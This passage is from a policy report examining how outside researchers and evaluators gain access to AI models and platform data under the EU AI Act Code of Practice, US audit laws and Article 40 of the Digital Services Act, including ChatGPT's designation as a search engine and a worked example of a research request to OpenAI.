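The Code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Companies also promise not to record or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

Anthropic had signed the Code by August 2025. In September it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after giving outside evaluators less than a week with the model. That is far less than the 20 working days mentioned in the Code, but it was not necessarily a breach, because the figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum and Anthropic might have qualified for an exemption.

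*Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises two exemptions from the requirement to use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it has shown that the new model is comparably safe to an existing one. It is also exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

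The exemption for comparably safe models saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the company itself judges whether the models are comparably safe. The other exemption, for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator, could become important if only a few organisations have the necessary skills and security. A company that advertised for evaluators on unattractive terms might receive no suitable applications. The requirement to make reasonable efforts should discourage this, though the AI Office would have to examine how the company searched.

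Before releasing a model, a company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks. It must attach the evaluators' reports where confidentiality permits and let the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. If no outsider tested the model, the company must explain which exemption applies.

Signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release. Accepted evaluators can study the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish the criteria they use to judge applications.

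Under the Code, an outside researcher can at least apply to study a model and know the criteria beforehand, but the company still makes the decision. The Code provides no coordinator to overrule the company, and no mediation or appeal. It also limits the work to systemic risks as the AI Act defines them. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A researcher might be able to present delusions as a form of manipulation. Even then, the promised access doesn't include users' conversations, so the researcher could test whether the model encourages a delusion but could not count the people affected.

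Signatories promise not to sue the evaluators or restrict their technical access in retaliation for their testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the signatory's procedure for disclosing flaws. The signatory may delay publication by up to 30 working days, or longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

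This resembles the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and the usual delay is shorter than the 90 days they suggested. But the Code seems to protect only evaluators the company has admitted. Reid Southen, who used an ordinary account to show that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, would probably not have qualified.

The drafters made outside evaluation less prominent as the Code developed. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, including one on independent external assessors. It had already dropped the performance indicators that earlier drafts used to make commitments measurable. The final version has ten commitments on safety and security. It keeps the promises on outside evaluation, but covers testing before release in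 an appendix and access after release in a measure on monitoring.

The companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, which contains the promises to evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it made none of these promises, though the AI Act's own duties and the Commission's powers still apply to it.

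A signatory that breaks a promise to an evaluator does not automatically break the law. It can argue that it met the Act's requirements in another way. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general legal validity, and according to a recital, following a code creates no legal presumption of compliance. If a company turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can report this to the AI Office but has no enforceable claim under the Code.

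### American audits and evaluators

American laws and commitments on advanced AI have so far concentrated on disclosure and auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, explains that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require the company to give any outsiders access.

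New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Such rules let researchers compare a company's published promises with its visible conduct, but do not let them check what the company has left out.

Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The duty gives auditors access, but a university team with a different question gains nothing from it directly.

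At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

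Because the companies will hire these auditors themselves, the arrangement looks like what Hartmann and colleagues call a second-party audit. Its value will depend partly on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. The companies could also withdraw from a voluntary accord, as platforms withdrew from their voluntary data schemes.

Members of Congress have put forward three broader proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would go:

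| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would give officials a continuing presence inside a company, which the European rules do not provide. An evaluator who works there every day could notice a problem before anyone knew to request documents about it. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its compulsory audits.

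None of the American measures, as these accounts describe them, gives independent researchers a right to apply for access to a model or to records of its use. The lapsed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have created a right to apply for access, but only to data from social media platforms.

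## What the platform right has delivered, 2023 to 2026

Researchers in the EU already have the kind of right that the lapsed American bill would have created. The duty to share public data has applied to the first designated platforms since 2023, and regulators have taken applications for non-public data since October 2025. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) describes the EU system as the only legally mandated system of access to platform data. The United Kingdom is preparing another, which will start in 2027 at the earliest.

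Platforms decide who gets public data, while regulators decide who gets non-public data. The two routes have run into different problems.

### Approval rates for public data

Nobody publishes a full count of applications for public data. Platforms used to disclose their figures under a voluntary code on disinformation, but Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* reports that the platforms it examined had stopped. The best public source is the DSA40 tracker, which the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin helps to run. It relies on researchers to report their own applications.

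In July 2026 the tracker contained 46 applications, according to the WIRED story *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. Platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, leaving 12 without a reported decision. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports rougher figures that the tracker's team gave at a conference in March. The table shows both sets of figures alongside those from TikTok and from the European Commission's decision against X.

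| | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker, July 2026 | Approved 11 of 13 | Rejected 11 of 23 |
| Tracker's team, March 2026 | Approved about three quarters | Rejected about three quarters |
| Other figures | TikTok says it approved 130 EU applications in the second half of 2025 | The Commission found that X accepted 4.7% of requests |

The two tracker figures for X look inconsistent, since 11 of 23 is slightly under half. They would be consistent if the March figure left out pending applications. For example, if 8 of the 23 were pending, X would have rejected 11 of the other 15, or 73%.

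We can't calculate an approval rate from TikTok's figure of 130 approvals, because the company did not tell WIRED how many applications it had received, but the figure does show how small the tracker's sample is. L. K. Seiling, who coordinates the project, thinks the true rejection rate is higher than the tracker suggests. The Commission's figure supports this for X. For other platforms, the tracker's rate could be too high or too low, because researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report than those who got the data. The percentages are unreliable, but all the evidence indicates that TikTok approves applicants much more readily than X.

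Approval rates also leave out people who never apply. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey of researchers. Most respondents who had applied had been rejected or had received no answer. Fifteen had not applied to X because they found its process problematic, and twelve had not applied to Meta for the same reason. Another 22 did not know that they could ask for data from Google Search.

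The platforms write their own application forms. X's has 11 required fields, while Meta's has 53 questions and asks for the applicant's date of birth. Scott and Seiling think a very short form can be as much of an obstacle as a long one, because it invites incomplete applications. They report that platforms decide most applications within one or two months but have sometimes taken more than 200 days. Democracy Reporting International says X can take over eight months.

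Platforms have also rejected applicants for reasons the law does not allow. Researchers anywhere in the world may apply if they study a risk in the EU, yet TikTok accepts applicants only from the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Economic Area. Seiling and colleagues report that other researchers were rejected because they lived outside the EU. A Brazilian group applied to X in October 2025 and received a final rejection in December "without further justification", according to NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*.

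### What approved researchers receive

An approved researcher may still receive little data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) included 27 people who had applied to a platform's access programme. Two had received all the data they requested, 16 part of it and nine none.

TikTok's high approval rate looks less impressive given the access that civil society groups receive. TikTok lets academics use an API but restricts civil society groups to a closed system that checks every script they run and returns only aggregated results. Article 40(12) does not distinguish between the two groups. Democracy Reporting International, itself a civil society group, argues that such a system suits sensitive data but is disproportionate for public posts.

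The API also has a daily quota, which TikTok says allows a team to collect up to 100,000 video and comment records. At that rate, collecting ten million records would take 100 days. The API is cheaper than buying tweets from X, but too slow for a team that wants to follow an election campaign as it happens.

Democracy Reporting International found that researchers could not get short-lived or short-form posts such as Reels, Stories and Shorts through the platforms' tools, although these formats attract much of users' attention. Researchers have also repeatedly found gaps and errors when comparing the data they received with data they had scraped (copied automatically from web pages). Most platforms' terms forbid scraping without permission, so checking the official data this way could break those terms.

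The platforms' terms also give them some influence over publication. TikTok requires a seven-day privacy review before publication, and Meta requires researchers to submit drafts. X can require researchers to delete their data within 24 hours of a written request. Some of these rules have good reasons, since users may want posts they have removed to disappear from research datasets too. But if researchers have to delete their data on demand, nobody can repeat the study.

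A rejected applicant has no independent body to turn to and can only complain to a regulator or sue. The voluntary code on disinformation had provided for such a body, but every very large platform and search engine that had signed the code withdrew from that commitment in January 2025.

### Democracy Reporting International against X

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit based in Berlin, has taken X to court twice. In April 2024 it applied to X for data to study political debate before Germany's next federal election, and X refused in November. The group sued on 4 February 2025 with the support of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German association that brings test cases on civil rights. Within days a Berlin court ruled in the group's favour, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews.

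The court then held a hearing and lifted its order, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that the non-profit had waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act quickly, typically within one or two months, and the non-profit had taken nearly three.

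The researchers still gained from the ruling of 13 May 2025, because the judge accepted that a German court could hear an Article 40 claim against a company based in Ireland. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presents this as the important part of the decision.

For its next project, on online debate before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, Democracy Reporting International set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge of the same court ruled that the group should have sued in Ireland. The group appealed, and on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide public data through its API, without quota limits, until 30 June.

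EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based, but they make an exception for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The court treated the refusal of data as a tort, so the group could sue at home instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive and the loser may face a large bill.

The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that Democracy Reporting International was an activist organisation with political aims. It found that a request for six months of public data around an election was proportionate, and accepted that coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference are systemic risks under the Digital Services Act.

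Alvarado Rincón and colleagues work for the two organisations that won, so they have reason to emphasise the ruling's importance, but they acknowledge that other German courts could decide differently. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act*, an overview he updated in October, that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act in court.

Even if other courts follow Berlin, few researchers could sue each time they apply. Duncan Allen, a research officer at Democracy Reporting International, told WIRED that the cases had taken "a lot of time and energy". The cases also concerned elections, whose fixed dates make it easy to show urgency. A team studying how a platform affects teenagers' mood over two years would find urgency much harder to show, and might have to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

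### The Commission's cases

The Commission can force a platform to change its rules for every researcher, but it has been slow. It closed its first case on researcher access with a settlement, in which the shopping platform AliExpress made legally binding commitments that allow researchers to collect public data by automated means, including scraping. Scott and Seiling consider these commitments a useful baseline for other companies.

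On 5 December 2025, more than two years after the duty began to apply, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, a €120 million penalty against X. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) puts the part for researcher access at €40 million. The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

The Commission objected to X's narrow rules on who could apply, its slow and poorly staffed reviews, its tight quotas and its ban on scraping. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the general principles are that a platform may not use prices to keep researchers out, refuse them because of their affiliation or location, or forbid scraping by contract. Democracy Reporting International and others have documented practices at several other companies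 that conflict with these principles.

Researchers learned the Commission's detailed reasoning when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision on 28 January 2026. The committee presented it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, see the publication as part of a long campaign against EU digital regulation. The committee has also published the names of European disinformation researchers, which may discourage others from applying.

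In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access through its API, better screening of applicants, faster decisions and fewer restrictions on scraping. It has six months, until January 2027, to deliver. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the plan even though the national regulators' board had found it inadequate overall. An outside reviewer will assess the results, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

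X is also challenging the decision in the EU's courts. It filed its case in February 2026 and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial". Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* warns that a victory for X could change what every platform owes researchers. A coalition of independent researchers has asked the court for permission to intervene.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as DW reported. The Commission's May 2026 list of results on researcher access included no final decision against either company, and none seems to have followed. TikTok considers its research tools compliant and says it would welcome more guidance. Meta calls its Content Library and API "the most comprehensive research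 tools to date".

### Applications for non-public data

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expected heavy demand for non-public data. It surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, before applications opened, and 89% planned to apply. Because researchers must apply separately for each platform, 103 respondents expected to submit a total of 602 applications in the first year, including 448 in the first six months.

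Regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the number that the survey's respondents alone had planned to submit in six months. Most applications concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

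The comparison is rough. Coimisiún na Meán described its figures as indicative. It distributed the survey through research networks, which probably reached the most enthusiastic people, and planning an application takes much less work than writing one. Still, optimism alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

No coordinator is known to have approved an application. In mid-2026 the law firm Matheson wrote that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request. On 16 September Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had approved no applications. Bruns (2026) recorded this in his notes on the talk, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. No later approval seems to have become public.

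By the time of Weller's talk, the normal limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications, since even one submitted on 19 May would have reached it around 10 September. Each must therefore have ended in refusal or withdrawal, or have run past the limit. The number in each group is not public.

### The rejected TikTok request

The fullest account of a refusal is in *If at first you don't succeed*, by two of the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, at two Dutch universities, wanted to study TikTok's part in Romania's presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a little-known politician who had been polling in single digits, won the first round, and Romania's Constitutional Court later annulled the result.

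The team suspected that hidden payments to influencers and political livestreams had unfairly amplified some candidates. It set out to measure the risks from monetised political content and to examine how openly people disclosed the payments and how TikTok and its users applied the platform's rules. The Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024, so the subject clearly fit the Digital Services Act.

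Some of the data the researchers requested, such as posts with particular hashtags, was public but hard to get through TikTok's faulty API. They also asked for non-public data, including records of videos shared outside the platform, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, through the Dutch regulator. The decision came from Coimisiún na Meán on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit. It found that they had failed five of the seven conditions:

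- they had not proved their status as researchers;
- they had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- they had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- they had not justified the data and the periods they asked for;
- they had not explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

This list does not include the disclosure of funding or the purpose of the research. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted that the team was studying a systemic risk. A narrow reading of that term, which scholars had worried would block research, does not appear to have been the problem here.

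The researchers' failure to prove their status is the oddest, since they worked full time at universities. Their documents were in neither English nor Irish, the only languages that Coimisiún na Meán accepts. Irish law governed the whole procedure and the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, but the team had assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover an application made in the Netherlands.

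Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They prepared their security and data plans to the standard that had won them research grants, and they applied before regulators had published most of their guidance, partly to test the system. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If several universities take part, they may need a contract settling who is liable for a data leak.

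The team's candour makes its account more believable, but the process is still partly at fault. Two members had taken part in an Article 40 pilot project run with the European Research Council and had published on the subject. If people with that preparation fail five of the seven conditions, an ordinary sociologist has little chance without expert help. The regulator could also have asked for a translation before counting the missing proof as a failure, but it is unclear whether it did.

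This application never got as far as an order to TikTok, so WIRED made an important mistake in reporting that the company refused it. WIRED also reports Iamnitchi's belief that the data might have shown who produced the pro-Georgescu content and profited from it. That is possible, but the team applied almost a year after the annulled vote and five months after its replacement in May 2025, so approval could have helped to explain what had happened but could not have affected either election.

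### Why there are so few applications and no known approvals

Platform resistance best explains the poor record on public data, where the companies decide who gets access. It explains less about non-public data, because a platform has no formal role until a coordinator has approved the researchers and sent the order. Pierri and colleagues report that some platforms alluded in meetings to possible legal action against researchers and NGOs. Fear of such action may have discouraged applicants. In the Irish survey, 43% of researchers named legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms as an obstacle.

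Platforms' resistance may also lead regulators to ask more of applicants. Matheson notes that a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may need to challenge the order in Ireland soon after receiving it. A regulator that expects such a challenge has good reason to demand a complete file. Goanta and Iamnitchi make a similar point about the need for applications that can withstand a challenge in court.

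The heavy burden of proof is therefore the best-supported explanation for the lack of approvals, although most of the detailed evidence comes from one case. It is consistent with Weller's talk, which described coordinators who go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval and who expect applicants to meet international standards for information security. Strict checks are reasonable for the private records of thousands of people, but harder to justify for the hashtag posts in the TikTok request, which were already public.

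Regulators may also lack staff. Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of its survey, and Seiling and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck. But it prepared for far more work than it received. The survey's respondents planned 317 applications concerning platforms in Ireland within six months, while regulators across the whole EU received 49 in nearly seven months. A staff shortage could slow each decision, especially the first ones, but the number of applications alone can't have overwhelmed the system.

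Lack of money better explains why so few people applied. It was the most common obstacle in the Irish survey, named by 58% of respondents. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, 21% had none, and another 20% said their funding was in progress or depended on getting the data. Pierri and colleagues write that researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to pay for the work of getting data. They want dedicated funding, standard data-sharing agreements, and training for regulators and universities' data protection officers.

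Equipment adds to the cost, because a coordinator may require a secure processing environment for sensitive records and only 39% of the survey's respondents had access to one. The others would have to arrange to use someone else's and explain why it was adequate.

Researchers and platforms also disagree about what counts as data. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines the word. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten submissions companies made while the Commission was drafting the detailed rules. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by building software to record something they do not already log.

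Meta's argument has some merit, because a right to existing records is different from a right to make a company carry out new measurements. But under that reading, a company that chooses not to measure a harm would have nothing to hand over. The Amazon and Booking.com position is weaker, because the delegated act's examples include records of changes to content moderation systems.

The same disagreement affects the platforms' data catalogues. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando listed the widest range of material, including tests of new features and documents on moderation. If Zalando can describe such material, larger companies presumably can too. Sparse catalogues make it harder for applicants to justify their requests, one of the conditions the TikTok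 team failed to meet.

### Published findings that depended on Article 40

By September 2026 there were no findings based on non-public data, because these require an approved application. It is less clear whether Article 40 has led to findings based on public data. TikTok says it has given more than 1,500 research teams access to its tools, and some have surely published. But a paper that used TikTok's API did not necessarily depend on Article 40, because TikTok opened a research API to American academics in February 2023, before the duty applied.

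The clearest published results concern the access system itself. Seiling and colleagues cite several studies of faults in the data that TikTok's research API provides, including an account of problems during the 2024 European elections. Another example is Annabell's analysis of the catalogues, which the delegated act required the companies to publish. These findings are useful and regulators can act on them, but legislators did not create the right for research on the access system.

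It is hard to name a published finding about a wider harm, such as election interference or damage to young people's mental health, that researchers could have reached only through Article 40. Democracy Reporting International's study of the Hungarian election is a plausible candidate, because X provided the data only under a court order. The account by Alvarado Rincón and colleagues appeared in March 2026, before the election, so it contains no results.

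Three years of experience with public data show that approval rates differ enormously when companies vet the researchers, and that a legal duty alone did not stop X from rejecting nearly everyone. Courts and fines have since led to an order and a set of promises. It should become clearer after January 2027 whether these will produce reliable access at X.

The route to non-public data has existed for little more than a year. Early delays were predictable because researchers, regulators and platforms were all using the procedure for the first time, and Pierri and colleagues did predict them. A second year without approvals would be much stronger evidence that the conditions are too strict. Until a coordinator sends the first reasoned request, nobody can tell whether a platform will provide complete data, offer something less useful, or go to court.

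## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, and what a right of access to models would add

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so researchers will soon be able to ask for OpenAI's data under Article 40. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms the same day, bringing the total to 28 services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot among them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

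### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets people enter a query to search, in principle, all websites. The text, as reproduced by EU Monitor, allows results "in any format", so a written answer can count as well as a list of links.

The original ChatGPT would not have met this definition, because it answered only from what its model learned in training. OpenAI has since added web search, and users no longer have to select it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the software determines which questions call for current web pages, then answers with links. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI did not contest this.

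In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Mast (2026) considers the classification defensible, partly because many people use chatbots as search engines. But he notes that legislators designed the Act for services that distribute other people's content. Chatbots also produce their own, so some of the rules do not fit perfectly.

The Commission's other option was to call ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that OpenAI might have liked this. Platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are other people's content. The Commission's announcement does not give liability as a reason for its decision, so liability may have had no influence.

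ChatGPT's search function was clearly above the threshold for EU users. OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million a month for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold (Southern, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026). It had reported 120.4 million in October 2025 (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026). The Commission had hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*), but it took until the end of August.

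### Conversations without a search

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159.1 million people who used the search function are only some of ChatGPT's European users. Many conversations involve no search. Stan relays an example from Politico in which the Act should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for.

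The narrow reading has a precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. The broader reading rests on Article 34, quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, which makes companies assess risks from their service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be a related system. The Commission announced that it would gain powers to examine the functions behind the designated services and "where applicable, any related system", but did not say whether chat is one.

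The model that summarises web pages can quite easily be called a related system, because it writes the search engine's answers. It is harder to argue that every conversation with that model is therefore part of a search engine. Many conversations mix the two, since ChatGPT may search for one reply and not for the next. A regulator that covered only the replies that used a search would have to split a single conversation about an election into regulated and unregulated parts, which is a practical reason to cover at least the whole of any conversation that includes a search.

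The dispute matters even more for research on delusions. People who come to believe that a chatbot is sentient may talk to it for weeks without needing anything from the web. The Commission lists users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess, but on the narrow reading a researcher could not demand access to most of the conversations in which that harm occurs. The Commission had not published the decision itself by 2 September, according to Mast, and its short announcement does not settle the dispute.

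### When the duties begin

News reports differ on when OpenAI must comply. Stanciuc's article gives both the end of November and "four months". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027.

Under Article 33(6), which Prighter reproduces, the duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission's announcement gives the deadline as "four months, i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, which is consistent with that deadline, but the exact day depends on when OpenAI received its notice. The end of November is wrong because it is only three months from 31 August.

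OpenAI must also complete its first assessment of systemic risks by the date its duties begin. Mast explains that missing this deadline has no automatic consequences, so the Commission would have to act. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will make the final decision on researchers' applications for ChatGPT data, because OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland.

### Earlier requests about AI features

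Researchers had already tried to use the Act to study generative AI inside other designated services. In February 2024 AlgorithmWatch requested data about chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules for such requests were not in place until 20 months later.

In the week those rules took effect, in October 2025, the group applied for data about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary. News organisations that lose those visits may no longer be able to pay for reporting.

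AlgorithmWatch's own tests show why it wanted internal data. In September 2025 it easily found AI Overviews about the German government, although Google claimed not to show such summaries on political topics. Several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. A month later the summaries were rarer. Outsiders could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint that the group and its allies had sent to the German regulator or had changed the feature for another reason.

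Vermeulen and Lemoine seem to have been mistaken when they wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access for this investigation. In its press release, AlgorithmWatch said that it was requesting the data, and elsewhere it said that the German coordinator still had to assess the request. On 16 September, Katrin Weller told the Hamburg conference that regulators had approved no applications at all. In late November, the list of publications about the Act on AlgorithmWatch's website still included nothing about an outcome. An unannounced approval since September is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

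X also blocked a request from AlgorithmWatch. In June 2025, the group asked for public data about accounts that promoted "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It did not ask for images made by X's chatbot, Grok. The request is easy to misunderstand because Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had obstructed AlgorithmWatch's research on sexualised AI images, and that article appeared during the scandal around New Year 2026, when Grok generated pictures of real people in bikinis without their consent.

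X replied that the group had not shown a connection with systemic risks in the EU, in wording it has used to reject many other applicants. The refusal is hard to defend, since the Act lists gender-based violence among those risks. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and received no answer. Apple's and Google's app stores provided data for the same project without much difficulty.

Another non-profit, AI Forensics, did study Grok's images. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of 20,000 sampled images that Grok generated on X showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures than X did.

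AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* points out that the Act did not then cover Grok's own website or app. The investigation that the Commission opened on 26 January therefore concerns Grok's functions within X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Act covered the same chatbot in only one of these places because it regulates services, not the models that run them.

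### A request to OpenAI about election news

Suppose an EU country holds a national election on 7 November 2027. A team at a Belgian university wants to know which news sources ChatGPT uses when people ask about the parties, and whether it uses some outlets more or less when OpenAI changes the software.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's own risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The subject fits the Digital Services Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes negative effects on media pluralism and elections.

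The team can start without Article 40 by putting a few thousand prepared questions to ChatGPT and recording the citations. This would show how ChatGPT answers those questions but not what voters ask. New test accounts also lack the stored "memory" of earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use to tailor its answers to real users.

Article 40(12) would not help researchers much. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe it as a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but normally only the person who asked a question sees the answer. Conversations that users have chosen to publish would not represent the rest well.

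So the team applies for non-public data under Article 40(4). It asks for:

- 10,000 randomly chosen election-related searches from each of the three months before the vote, with names and account details removed;
- the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for each search, the pages it cited, and whether the user opened them;
- the dates of changes to the way ChatGPT selects sources, and the results of any tests of those changes;
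- any rules that favour or exclude particular publishers, including publishers that OpenAI pays for content;
- a comparable sample of election questions that ChatGPT answered without a search.

The team has to justify the sample size, because the data must be necessary and proportionate. If an outlet's true share of citations is p and the sample contains n searches with one citation each, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an outlet with a 5% share, that is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 searches, 0.4 with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. A rise from 5% to 6% would stand out with 10,000 searches a month, so the team would find it hard to explain why it needed a million.

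OpenAI may reply that it has never labelled searches as election-related. The team could offer to sort them itself in a secure processing environment, but if only 1% of searches concern the election, it would have to go through a million to find 10,000. That would expose many more people's unrelated searches, including questions about their health or marriages. A better compromise would be for OpenAI to run a filter written by the team, and for the team to check a small random sample of the discarded searches for mistakes.

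The most serious dispute is likely to be over the questions that ChatGPT answered without a search. The team needs them because the software determines when to search. Suppose ChatGPT ran a search for 60% of election questions in August but 30% in October. Each newspaper's share of citations might stay the same while voters saw half as many citations, and a study of searches alone would miss this.

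OpenAI could argue that these conversations lie outside the designated service. That is not one of the two grounds on which a company may ask a coordinator to amend a request, so OpenAI might have to take the argument to an Irish court. The team could reply that it is studying what triggers a search in the search engine, which is surely part of its design. A psychiatrist seeking conversations that have nothing to do with searching would have a weaker argument.

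If the team applied on 1 February 2027, the timetable would be the same as for the invented request about dieting videos. Access would begin on about 21 June if OpenAI accepted the request, and on about 19 October if it objected at every stage. Both dates assume the request is approved, which is the least certain step. The later date would leave 19 days before the vote, too few to analyse the data and publish a careful result, though the study could still inform the next election.

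### How far Article 40 reaches into an AI company

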